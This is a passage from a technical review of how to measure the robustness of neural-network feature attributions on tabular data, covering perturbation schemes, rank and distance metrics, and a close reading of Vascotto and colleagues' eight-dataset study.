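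where a flip draws one of the other categories at random. Both $\sigma$ and $\gamma_{cat}$ are 0.05 by default. In standardised columns, a noise level of 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation. For the loan applicant, that means typical changes of €600 in income, €250 in debt and ten weeks in the job, plus a 5% chance of no longer renting.

Independent noise disregards the relations between columns. Vascotto and colleagues therefore propose a second scheme, which moves the input a little towards a real record. It uses medoids. A medoid is the most central member of a cluster, so unlike a mean it is an actual row of the table. The scheme has four steps:

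1. Group the validation records into clusters of ten records on average.
2. For each cluster's medoid, list the $k_M$ nearest other medoids (five by default).
3. Find the cluster that the input belongs to and pick one medoid $x^M$ at random from its list.
4. Move the numerical columns part of the way to $x^M$, and copy each category from $x^M$ with a small probability.

The last step is

$$\tilde x_{num}=(1-\bar\alpha)\,x_{num}+\bar\alpha\,x^M_{num},\quad \bar\alpha\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(100\alpha,\,100(1-\alpha)\big)$$

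$$\tilde x_{cat}=\begin{cases}x^M_{cat}&\text{with probability }\alpha_{cat}\\ x_{cat}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha=\alpha_{cat}=0.05$ by default. The Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, here with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. The paper calls $\alpha$ the probability of perturbing a numerical variable, but in the formula it is the average fraction of the distance that the input travels.

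Suppose the chosen medoid is a homeowner who earns €48,000, owes €20,000 and has been in the job for four years. With $\bar\alpha=0.05$, the copy of the applicant earns €42,300, owes €18,100 and has been in the job for 2.1 years. The copy has a 5% chance of also being a homeowner.

The two schemes change the input by different amounts, even though all their defaults are 0.05. A random flip always changes the category, while the medoid often already has the applicant's category. The medoid scheme's numerical step also shrinks where medoids lie close together. Vascotto and colleagues found higher robustness with medoid-based copies and attribute this to the copies being on-manifold, but smaller steps could explain part of the difference. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to compare the schemes at the same average distance from the input.

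Purely categorical tables need larger flip probabilities. The mushroom dataset that Vascotto and colleagues use has 21 features, all categorical. Flipping each with a probability of 0.05 would leave 34% of the copies ($0.95^{21}$) identical to the original, and these would count as perfectly robust. They raised the probability to 0.15, which cuts that share to 3%.

Other studies use different settings. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) make 50 noisy copies of each input, with a noise level of 0.05, and change each binary column with a probability of 0.03. If those binary columns come from one-hot encoding, changing them independently can produce an applicant who is recorded as both renting and owning, or who has no housing status.

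*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of explanation methods for tabular data, reduces the noise level $\sigma$ in its robustness tests to 0.00001. It flips categorical values with probability $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the average size of the noise, so that numerical and categorical columns change by the same amount on average. At this noise level, the probability is eight in a million, so in practice only the numerical columns change.

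Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use two perturbations besides Gaussian noise. The first replaces random entries with their column's median, as an analyst might do with missing values. The second shuffles some of the features between records. Shuffling preserves each column's distribution but breaks its relation to the other columns, so it can produce records unlike any in the data.

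Table width also matters because the same noise per column moves an input further in a wider table. Noise of 0.05 in every column moves an input a straight-line distance of about 0.13 in a table with seven columns and 0.39 in one with 60. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) instead fixes the total distance at 0.1 and tries 50 random directions, so each column moves less in a wider table. A study that compares tables of different widths should state whether it held the noise per column or the total distance constant.

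### Keeping copies with the same prediction

After generating the copies, the analyst discards any that the network assigns to a different class from the original input. Vascotto and colleagues generate 100 copies per input and tune the settings on each dataset so that, on average, at least 95% keep the original prediction. OpenXAI generates 1,000 and selects 100 that keep it.

Tuning for survival makes the size of the change depend on the dataset. In the random scheme, Vascotto and colleagues settled on a noise level of 0.05 for Adult but only 0.001 for an ocean circulation dataset. The two robustness scores therefore measure responses to changes that differ fiftyfold in size.

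An average survival rate of 95% can also hide individual inputs that lose most of their copies. These inputs are the closest to a change of class, and their scores are based only on the few copies that kept the original class. Reporting the number of surviving copies per input reveals these cases. The filter depends only on the predicted class, so it keeps a copy even if the probability of default drops from 0.95 to 0.51.

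All three methods should receive the same surviving copies, so that differences between their scores cannot come from which copies were sampled. This takes a lot of computation because, with 1,000 test records and 100 copies of each, every method has to produce about 100,000 attributions. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs about five million gradients to do this.

### Comparing feature orders

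Vascotto and colleagues define the robustness of a method at an input $x$ as the mean Spearman correlation between its attribution $e(x)$ and those of the copies in the neighbourhood $\mathcal N$:

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{\tilde x\in\mathcal N}\rho\big(e(x),e(\tilde x)\big),\qquad \rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^m(r_i-\tilde r_i)^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, and $r_i$ and $\tilde r_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two attributions. The formula for $\rho$ holds only when no two features tie. The applicant's feature order is debt, years in the job, income, housing. If a copy has the order years in the job, income, debt, housing, then debt has moved two places, and years in the job and income have moved one place each. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is $1-36/60=0.4$.

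The score used by Vascotto and colleagues is an average of Spearman correlations, so it can range from −1 to 1. Mikriukov and colleagues give this range, but Vascotto and colleagues state that the score lies between 0 and 1 by definition. Negative scores may be uncommon, since small changes to the input may rarely reverse a feature order. However, setting them to zero or dropping the minus sign makes an unstable method look more stable than it is.

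Scores from tables of different widths are not comparable. When two adjacent features swap places, two ranks change by 1, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation falls by

$$\frac{6\times2}{m(m^2-1)}=\frac{12}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Swapping two adjacent features in otherwise identical rankings lowers Spearman's rank correlation by 12/336, or 0.036, when there are seven features, as in the beans dataset of Vascotto and colleagues. With the 21 features of their mushroom dataset, the same swap lowers it by 12/9,240, or 0.0013, so the drop is about 27 times as large in the narrower table.

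The same change in ranking lowers the Spearman correlation more when a table has fewer features. If the most important of $m$ features drops to last place and all the others move up by one, the correlation is $1-6/(m+1)$, which is 0.25 for seven features and 0.73 for 21. A fixed threshold for calling an explanation robust, such as the default of 0.80 that Vascotto and colleagues use, is therefore stricter for tables with fewer features. Comparisons between methods on the same table avoid this problem because $m$ is the same.

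Spearman correlation gives every position in the feature ranking the same weight, so swapping the top two features lowers it as much as swapping the bottom two, although only the first swap would change what a bank tells an applicant. It also doesn't measure the gaps between scores, so features with scores near zero can trade places at random and lower the correlation without any meaningful change in the attribution.

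A change in a score's sign can affect the correlation only if the features are ranked by signed score. Mikriukov and colleagues rank them by absolute score. If the applicant's score for income changes from −0.3 to +0.3, that ranking stays the same and the correlation is 1, even though income now counts against the applicant. If the features were ranked by signed score, income and housing would swap places and the correlation would be 0.8. Vascotto and colleagues use both rankings, depending on which combined explanation they compare the methods with.

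Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation, is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both attributions, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. One adjacent swap lowers it by $4/(m(m-1))$, which is 0.095 for seven features and 0.0095 for 21. This drop still shrinks as the table gets wider, but more slowly than it does for Spearman correlation. Mikriukov and colleagues prefer $\tau$ for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps.

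Top-$k$ overlap covers only the features at the head of the order. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which uses it to compare attributions with known correct ones, defines it as

$$\frac{|\mathcal T\cap\mathcal P|}{k}$$

For robustness, $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal P$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked features for the input and for the copy. The measure depends only on which features are in these two sets, not on their order. If the applicant's two main features, debt and years in the job, swap ranks, the top-2 overlap is still 1. OpenXAI includes a stricter variant, rank agreement, which also requires each shared feature to have the same rank in both. In this example it would be 0.

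The choice of $k$ needs some care. Two random sets of three features overlap by 43% on average in a table with seven features but by only 14% in one with 21. A near tie between positions $k$ and $k+1$ can also produce large fluctuations that disappear with a different $k$. When OpenXAI compares attributions with known correct ones, it avoids choosing $k$ by computing the overlap for every possible $k$ and taking the area under the resulting curve. The same could be done for robustness, but this would give weight to features that nobody reports.

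### One-hot columns and shared zeros

One-hot encoding can make a rank correlation almost meaningless. The applicant's housing takes up three columns, two of which contain zeros. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP all give a score of zero to any column that contains a zero. The applicant's attribution over all six columns is (−0.3, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0), and any copy that also rents will have zeros for its last two scores too.

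These shared zeros count as agreement. Suppose a copy reverses the order of the four real features, so that housing comes first and debt last. The Spearman correlation is −1 over the four features but +0.41 over all six columns, because the two zeros share the average rank of 5.5 in both attributions.

The distortion grows with the number of categories. When an attribution has $m$ non-zero scores, $z$ shared zeros and $n=m+z$ columns, and the features are ranked by absolute score, a complete reversal of the real features gives

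$$\rho=\frac{3zn-(m^2-1)}{3zn+(m^2-1)}$$

For 21 features with five categories each, there are 84 zeros in 105 columns, and a complete reversal scores 0.97.

Before ranking, Vascotto and colleagues use what they call reverse encoding to give each original feature a single attribution score. A categorical feature has one column per category, and they keep only the score of the observed category. For example, an attribution of (0, 0, $u$, 0) for a feature with four categories becomes $u$.

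Reverse encoding also keeps the correlation from understating robustness. If the housing value in a copy changes from renting to owning, the non-zero score moves to a different column. A correlation over the columns would count this as two changes of rank, even if housing matters as much as before. With reverse encoding, the analyst compares the score for renting with the score for owning.

Reverse encoding is safe only with a zero baseline. Vascotto and colleagues state as a general property of the three methods that a zero input gets a zero score, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT guarantee this only when the column's baseline is also zero. If the baseline is the training average, the applicant's zero in the "owning" column differs from it and can get a nonzero score. Keeping only the score for "renting" would discard that score, and the remaining scores would no longer add up to the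 change in the output. Adding up the scores of all of a feature's columns keeps it, and gives the same result as reverse encoding when the baseline is zero.

Some ties can remain, for example when several numerical features equal their baseline values. The analyst should then compute the Pearson correlation between average ranks, as standard statistical software does, because the formula with squared differences is exact only without ties.

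### Comparing the scores themselves

Rank measures discard the size of the scores. Other measures use the distance between two attributions, usually the Euclidean distance, written $\|\cdot\|$ below.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide this distance by the distance between the inputs and look for the largest ratio within a radius $\epsilon$:

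$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(\tilde x)\|}{\|x-\tilde x\|}$$

This is a local Lipschitz estimate, named after the mathematical term for a bound on how fast a function can change. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and searched for the worst copy with an optimiser limited to 200 evaluations, or 40 for slower methods. The formula doesn't require the predicted class to stay the same, but Agarwal and colleagues add that condition when they restate it.

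Small steps make little sense for categorical data, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict the maximum to real test records within the radius. This guarantees realistic neighbours, but an isolated record may have none. One-hot encoding makes the problem worse, because changing one category moves an input by $\sqrt2$, so any smaller radius excludes every record that differs in any category.

Yeh and colleagues drop the division and define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution within a radius $r$:

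$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le r}\|e(\tilde x)-e(x)\|$$

Maximum sensitivity is never larger than $r$ times the exact Lipschitz value for the same radius. Unlike the Lipschitz value, it stays finite when an attribution jumps. For example, the epsilon-LRP score for the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ jumps by about 10 at $x=10$. The Lipschitz ratio is about 500 between 9.99 and 10.01, and about 5,000 between 9.999 and 10.001. A more thorough search can raise the ratio without limit, while maximum sensitivity remains about 10. However, maximum sensitivity does not distinguish a change caused by a tiny step from one that needed the whole radius.

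Both measures depend on the scale of the attribution, which differs between the three methods. In the worked network of the previous section, LRP gives (2, 1) and DeepLIFT gives (1/2, 1/2). If a small change to the input altered each attribution by 10% of its length, LRP would score as about three times less robust on both measures. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no value of their measure is ideal in general and that they use it only to compare methods. Such a comparison is fair only after the analyst puts the attributions on a common scale, for instance by dividing each change by the length of the original attribution.

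### Relative stability

Agarwal and colleagues build such a correction into three measures. They also object that the Lipschitz estimate treats the network as if it behaved the same way on all similar inputs. The network can predict the same class for two inputs through different internal computations, and faithful attributions for those inputs should then differ. Their three measures therefore divide the relative change in the attribution by the change in the input, in the network's internal values, and in its output, respectively.

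Relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(\tilde x)}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-\tilde x}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where the fractions inside the norms divide entry by entry, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability replaces $x$ and $\tilde x$ in the denominator with the values of a hidden layer. Relative output stability replaces the first term of the denominator with $\|h(x)-h(\tilde x)\|$, the change in the logits. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so higher values are worse.

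The constant only keeps the denominator from being zero. The numerator also divides by each feature's score, so it is undefined whenever a score is zero. With a zero baseline, this happens in every one-hot column whose value is zero. Agarwal and colleagues used the training averages as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which avoids many of that method's zero scores.

OpenXAI later adopted a version that divides whole norms instead of single entries:

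$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\frac{\|x\|}{\|e(x)\|}\,\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\|e(x)-e(\tilde x)\|}{\|x-\tilde x\|}$$

This is the Lipschitz ratio times $\|x\|/\|e(x)\|$. It fails only if the entire attribution is zero. On standardised data, an applicant with average values in all numerical columns has a small $\|x\|$ and so gets a better score for the same instability. OpenXAI also bases output stability on probabilities instead of logits and divides their change by their size, so its values are not comparable with those in the earlier paper.

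Representation stability depends on the choice of layer. For neural networks, Agarwal and colleagues use the weighted sums of the first hidden layer before the ReLU. These sums are a linear function of the input, so the distance between the sums for two inputs does not depend on whether a ReLU has switched between those inputs. This choice fits poorly with the aim of detecting different routes through the network. The values after the ReLU, or those of a deeper layer, would be more informative.

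The three relative measures differ less than their definitions suggest when used to compare Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, because their denominators depend on the network and the copy but not on the attribution method. For any single copy, the ratio between two methods' scores is therefore the same under all three measures. The ranking of methods can change only because a different copy may score worst under each measure, or because each measure weights the inputs differently in the average.

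### One change, several answers

Suppose the applicant's debt rises by €100, from 1.60 to 1.62 in standardised units. The logit for default rises by only 0.01, but all four scores double, from (−0.3, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1) to (−0.6, 1.8, 0.8, 0.2). LRP under the epsilon rule can produce such a jump when the changed input crosses a kink in the network's function. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT cannot, because their scores must add up to the difference between the logit and its baseline value, and that difference has grown by 0.01 while the sum of the scores has grown from 1.1 to 2.2.

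The feature order is unchanged, so every rank measure gives a perfect robustness score. The distance between the two attributions is 1.03, equal to the length of the original attribution. The table gives the value of each measure for this one copy, with housing as a single feature in the entry-by-entry versions.

| Measure | Value | Value for an unchanged attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 |
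| Kendall's $\tau$ | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 1.03 | 0 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 52 | 0 |
| Relative input stability, whole norms | 110 | 0 |
| Relative input stability, entry by entry | 160 | 0 |
| Relative output stability, entry by entry | 200 | 0 |

The last four values are large mainly because the change in the input or output is small, and they have no common scale.

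Measures also differ in how they combine results from the copies. Vascotto and colleagues take the mean, while the distance measures above take the maximum. If 99 copies leave the feature order unchanged and one reverses it, the mean Spearman correlation is 0.98, but the worst is −1. As the analyst tries more copies, the maximum distance can rise but never fall, so a value from 50 copies is not comparable with one from 200. A mean becomes more precise with more copies but does not drift upwards. The mean describes what usually happens to an applicant's explanation, and the maximum is more suitable if someone might deliberately search for a damaging change.

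### How far down a feature order is reliable

A single score for the whole order does not tell the bank how many reasons it can safely report. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure for this, called $k$-stability. They run a method 50 times on the same input and treat each feature's scores as a distribution. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, they measure how little the distributions overlap:

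$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair of the top $k$ features is at least a chosen threshold apart (0.9 in the experiments).

The measure is designed for methods with a random component, such as LIME and SHAP, which sample altered inputs to estimate their scores. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP have no random component, so each feature's score distribution is a single value, and any two features with different scores are perfectly separable. All three methods would therefore get the maximum $k$, which shows that their scores are repeatable but not whether they are robust.

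An analyst could adapt the idea by replacing the 50 runs with the copies in a neighbourhood. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, Conti and colleagues derive

$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting $d=0.9$ gives $\Phi(z)=0.909$ and $z=1.34$, so two features are separable if their mean scores lie at least 2.7 standard deviations apart.

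Suppose the applicant's absolute scores average 0.9 for debt, 0.4 for years in the job, 0.3 for income and 0.1 for housing, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the copies. The required gap is then about 0.13. Debt is separable from years in the job, but years in the job is not separable from income, so $k$ is 2.

Even so, the bank cannot safely report two reasons. The definition compares only the features within the top $k$, so it does not check whether the second feature is separable from the third. Here it is not, and in some copies income would take second place. For choosing a set of reasons, Conti and colleagues offer a group version, which requires every feature inside the set to be separable from every feature outside it. By that standard, the bank can report debt alone or all three of debt, years in the job and income, but not just the top two.

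The overlap between two features' score distributions does not show whether the scores move together. If the scores for years in the job and income rise and fall by the same amount in every copy, their distributions can overlap even though their order never changes. Counting the share of copies in which one feature outranks the other avoids this problem and needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

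### Why a perfect score can be worthless

No measure in this section can distinguish an ideal method from the earlier example of a method that returns the same four numbers, all different, for every applicant. That method's Spearman correlation and top-$k$ overlap are 1 for every copy, and its Lipschitz estimate, maximum sensitivity and relative stability scores are all 0, the best possible value. Conti and colleagues point out that arbitrary but distinct constants also get the maximum $k$-stability.

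A method does not have to be completely constant to benefit. Let $c$ be a fixed vector and mix it into any attribution:

$$e_\lambda(x)=(1-\lambda)\,e(x)+\lambda c$$

The constant part cancels when we subtract two attributions, so the distance between them shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.9$, the maximum sensitivity falls to a tenth of its original value, although the attributions provide no more information about the network. If the entries of $c$ are far enough apart, the features also have the same order for every input.

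Spearman correlation is undefined when an attribution gives every feature the same score, because the features then have no order. Vascotto and colleagues mention attributions that consist entirely of zeros because the signal vanished on its way back through the network. An analyst who drops such inputs without reporting it averages over only the remaining ones, and one who counts two zero vectors as identical gives the method a better robustness score for failing.

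A simple safeguard is to compute the same similarity between different applicants. If a method's attributions correlate at 0.97 between an applicant and their perturbed copies but also at 0.95 between randomly chosen applicants, most of the apparent robustness comes from a feature ranking that hardly varies across the table. That ranking could be correct, because one or two features may dominate every prediction, but checking this requires a test of faithfulness.

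A good method should not aim for perfect robustness. Yeh and colleagues note that an explanation may be sensitive because the network itself is. According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, how much of this sensitivity an attribution should reflect depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the influences that hold across similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that explanations for this second purpose may have to be even more robust than the network.

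## The eight-dataset comparison by Vascotto and colleagues

The finding that Integrated Gradients was the least robust of the three methods on Adult comes from a study of eight tabular datasets. The study has two versions. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) posted the first, *Can you trust your explanations?*, on the preprint server arXiv. In April 2025 they replaced it with a revised version, *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, which they presented at the xAI 2025 conference in Istanbul. The conference proceedings, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2025), contain the same results as the revised version.

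Vascotto and colleagues mainly aimed to merge the three methods' attributions into a single explanation and to flag predictions whose explanation is unstable, rather than to rank the methods. They therefore report detailed results for the merged explanation and very little about each method on its own.

### Data, networks and settings

Six of the datasets come from the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. Their tasks are to identify varieties of dry bean, malignant tumours, poisonous mushrooms, good white wines, high earners (Adult), and bank customers who will accept an offer. The other two are HELOC, which contains applications for home equity credit, and a dataset of ocean circulation patterns. The table describes the datasets as they appear in the revised version.

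| Dataset | Classes | Numerical features | Categorical features | Test records | Training accuracy of the three networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 7 | 7 | 0 | 500 | 93.4, 93.4, 89.5 |
| Cancer | 2 | 15 | 0 | 50 | 99.5, 99.8, 99.2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 0 | 21 | 400 | 100, 100, 100 |
| White wine | 2 | 9 | 0 | 200 | 89.2, 89.1, 86.6 |
| Adult | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1,000 | 91.4, 91.4, 91.1 |
| Bank | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1,000 | 92.0, 91.8, 91.5 |
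| HELOC | 2 | 14 | 2 | 500 | 85.5, 85.6, 85.0 |
| Ocean | 6 | 8 | 0 | 10,000 | 92.0, 87.9, 92.3 |

The feature counts exclude strongly correlated columns, which Vascotto and colleagues removed to keep the altered copies realistic and to prevent correlation from distorting the attributions. They sometimes removed many columns. The dry bean table has 16 features in the repository, and they kept seven. The results therefore apply to tables without strongly correlated features. A bank that keeps several overlapping measures of debt may see less stable feature rankings, because the network can shift its reliance between those measures.

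They trained three fully connected networks for each dataset. Model 1 is the baseline, Model 2 has more layers and more units, and Model 3 is smaller, with two hidden layers. All use ReLUs except the ocean networks, which use tanh. The results for individual methods come from Model 1 alone. They used Models 2 and 3 mainly to check whether the networks tend to disagree on predictions with unstable explanations.

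Vascotto and colleagues used Captum's implementations of all three attribution methods. Their networks end in a softmax, even for two classes, so the attributions explain the probability of the predicted class rather than its logit. The researchers chose the softmax to reduce the number of all-zero attributions.

Vascotto and colleagues chose LRP's gamma rule for the same reason and applied it to every layer. They print the simple version of the formula, which has a problem with negative inputs that could affect the five numerical features of the Adult dataset. The problem cannot arise in the first layer of the mushroom networks, because its inputs are all 0 or 1.

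Vascotto and colleagues do not state the baseline for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the number of steps for Integrated Gradients, or the value of gamma. The baseline was probably zero, because they rely on zero inputs getting zero scores. The number of steps matters more for a study of robustness, since using too few gives a coarse approximation that can add instability to Integrated Gradients. Readers can't rule this out for Adult without knowing how many steps were used.

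Vascotto and colleagues measured robustness as the mean Spearman correlation, computed from 100 altered copies of each record. They used both the random and the medoid-based schemes to make the copies, but the results for individual methods on the Adult dataset are for medoid-based copies.

### What the study shows about the three methods

The evidence on Adult is a figure showing the distribution of robustness scores over the 1,000 test records. Integrated Gradients has the lowest average, below both DeepLIFT and LRP. The figure covers feature rankings by absolute score and by signed score, and Vascotto and colleagues do not distinguish between them when they describe the result. The first version of the study reports the same finding for absolute scores, with distributions for both the test records and 8,045 validation records, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why Integrated Gradients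 scores lowest on this network.

The size of the gap is harder to judge. In the text, Vascotto and colleagues do not give an average for any method, rank DeepLIFT against LRP, or report the share of records on which Integrated Gradients was the least robust. A low average could come from slightly lower scores on most records or from very low scores on a few, and the difference matters to a bank that has to explain individual decisions.

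In the revised version, the researchers added the caveat that this result depends on the dataset. This is their only statement about how the three methods compare beyond Adult. They give no table of scores by method for all eight datasets, so readers cannot tell on which of the other seven the order changed, or which method came last there. Readers who need those scores would have to start from the researchers' code on GitHub.

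A smaller study from the same group, *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues, 2025), does report scores for each method. The researchers trained a network to predict frost damage in Polish municipalities from eight numerical weather features. Only about 1% of the records are frost events. The researchers measured robustness on the roughly 300 frost events in the test set, using the same score and medoid-based copies.

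| Method | Mean robustness (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 97.69 | 2.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.34 | 8.35 |
| LRP | 76.77 | 15.70 |
| Combined explanation | 79.03 | 12.56 |

LRP comes last here, which supports the caveat about Adult. The gaps are large compared with the sampling error. If the 300 events were independent, each mean would have a standard error below one percentage point. The true error is probably larger, because frosts on the same day in neighbouring municipalities are hardly independent.

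DeepLIFT was more robust than Integrated Gradients in both studies, so the reversal is between Integrated Gradients and LRP. The data may not have caused it. For the frost network, Vascotto and colleagues used LRP's epsilon rule instead of the gamma rule, because the epsilon rule produced the fewest all-zero attributions on this dataset. They note that the choice of rule can change the results significantly. The frost network also ends in a sigmoid instead of a softmax, and the scores cover only the rare class. Separating the effect of the data from that of the rule would require running both rules on both datasets.

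### Robust shares at a threshold of 0.80

For all eight datasets, the study reports how often a merged explanation was robust. It merges explanations in two ways. The combined explanation is a weighted average of the three methods' feature rankings, and the averaged attributions are the mean of the three attribution vectors after each is scaled to the same length.

A record counts as robust only if its own robustness score and the score predicted for it from similar validation records are both at least 0.80. If only its own score reaches 0.80, the record counts as uncertain. All figures are percentages of the test records, for Model 1 and medoid-based copies.

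| Dataset | Combined: robust | Combined: uncertain | Averaged: robust | Averaged: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 74.6 | 7.2 | 93.0 | 2.2 |
| Cancer | 62.0 | 12.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mushroom | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White wine | 7.5 | 26.5 | 56.5 | 11.0 |
| Adult | 63.4 | 7.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| Bank | 65.2 | 7.1 | 44.6 | 16.4 |
| HELOC | 62.8 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 14.0 |
| Ocean | 79.1 | 5.6 | 53.5 | 16.0 |

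Even these two ways of merging the same attributions rank differently across datasets. Averaging gives the larger robust share on beans, cancer, white wine and Adult, while the combined explanation gives the larger share on bank, HELOC and ocean. The order on HELOC depends on the second test, since averaging would lead by 74.6% to 72.0% if a record's own score were enough to count it as robust.

Part of the difference may come from the measure, because the combined explanation ranks features by absolute score, while the averaged attributions keep their signs.

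One unstable method can lower the combined explanation's score, so the table does not measure how robust Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP are individually on each dataset. On the frost data, the combined explanation scored 79.03%, although two of its three components scored 89.34% and 97.69%. One of the methods could therefore be robust on most of the white wines despite the combined score of 7.5%, but the table does not show whether any of them is, or which one.

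The shares also depend heavily on the threshold. A record with a score of 0.79 counts the same as one with 0.20. Vascotto and colleagues attribute the low shares for mushroom and white wine to the common threshold and say that a threshold chosen for each dataset would be lower. For the combined explanation on mushroom, they chose 0.70. In the first version, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 increased the average share of uncertain records from 7.3% to 13.2%.

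A fixed threshold is stricter for tables with fewer features, but this cannot explain the result for the mushroom dataset, which has the most features in the study.

The cancer figures are also uncertain because they come from only 50 test records. The combined explanation was robust for 31 of them, which, given sampling error alone, is compatible with a true share of about 48% to 74%. The true share for cancer may well be no different from that for beans.

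### The first version and the revised version

Both versions report how many test records had a combined explanation that scored at least 0.80, without the second test. Four of the counts are identical. The others changed, and the count for mushroom fell from 276 to 5.

| Dataset | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Beans | 409 of 500 | 409 of 500 |
| Cancer | 37 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
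| Mushroom | 276 of 400 | 5 of 400 |
| Wine | 236 of 300 | 68 of 200 |
| Adult | 838 of 1,000 | 705 of 1,000 |
| Bank | 934 of 1,000 | 723 of 1,000 |
| HELOC | 360 of 500 | 360 of 500 |
| Ocean | 8,475 of 10,000 | 8,475 of 10,000 |

The two wine results are not comparable, because the dataset itself is different. The first version has 6,497 wines in seven classes and the revised version has 4,898 white wines in two. For the other seven datasets, a comparison of the two texts turns up these changes in the described procedure:

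- The settings for altered copies had to keep the predicted class for 97% of the copies on average in the first version, and for at least 95% in the revised one.
- The first version's method section has the medoids come from the training data, and the revised version takes them from the validation data.
- The revised formula for the gamma rule has an extra $\epsilon$ in the denominator.
- The revised list of preprocessing steps includes standardisation of the numerical columns, which the first list does not mention.
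- The formula for the combined explanation penalises features on whose sign the methods disagree. The first version counts the methods that agree and the revised one counts those that disagree.

Some of these changes may be only in wording. The experiments section of the first version already gives the validation data as the source of the medoids. The number of mushroom clusters is consistent with this, since Vascotto and colleagues aimed for about ten records per cluster, and 120 clusters fits the 1,225 validation records, not the 6,498 training records. The two ways of counting signs are equivalent if every method either agrees or disagrees. Standardisation does not affect the mushroom dataset, which has no numerical columns.

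Both versions also list the same perturbation settings for the mushroom dataset: 120 medoids, a choice among the ten nearest, and a 0.15 probability of copying each category.

Both versions probably also used the same networks, at least for Adult and bank. The percentages in the first version imply that the three networks disagreed about the class of 101 Adult records and 56 bank records. The revised percentages imply the same totals but divide them differently between robust and non-robust records. Retrained networks would be unlikely to reproduce both totals.

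Mushroom, Adult and bank, the three datasets whose counts changed although their data did not, each have at least seven categorical features, while the four datasets with identical counts have at most two. This pattern is not enough to identify the change responsible, and the revised paper does not mention the difference in counts.

Anyone citing a robust share from this study should therefore name the version. Bank had the largest share of records above the threshold in the first version, but it is behind ocean and beans in the revised one. The finding about Integrated Gradients on Adult appears in both versions, although the count for the combined explanation on that dataset fell by 133 records.

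### Why the datasets are hard to compare

Vascotto and colleagues tuned the perturbation strength separately for each dataset. The table shows the settings for medoid-based copies. The step is how far numerical features move towards the chosen medoid, as an average fraction of the distance to it. The last column is the average number of categories a copy takes from the medoid, including any that the record already had. It is calculated as the number of categorical features times the probability of copying each one.

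| Dataset | Numerical step | Probability of copying a category | Categories taken per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 0.10 | – | – |
| Cancer | 0.10 | – | – |
| Mushroom | – | 0.15 | 3.15 |
| White wine | 0.15 | – | – |
| Adult | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Bank | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| HELOC | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Ocean | 0.05 | – | – |

Mushroom and white wine have the lowest robust shares for the combined explanation, and also the strongest perturbation settings. The fraction of the distance to a medoid that a record moves is three times as large for white wine as for Adult. A mushroom copy adopts about nine times as many categories as an Adult copy. Larger changes to the input could therefore explain some of the gap between the robust shares of 63.4% for Adult and 0.0% for mushroom.

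The same setting can also produce changes of different sizes. Adult and ocean both have a numerical step of 0.05, but the distance to a medoid can differ between them, as the noise level in the random scheme does. If ocean's medoids are close together, its high robust share of 79.1% may partly reflect very small steps. The study does not report how far the copies ended up from their originals, which would have let readers check this.

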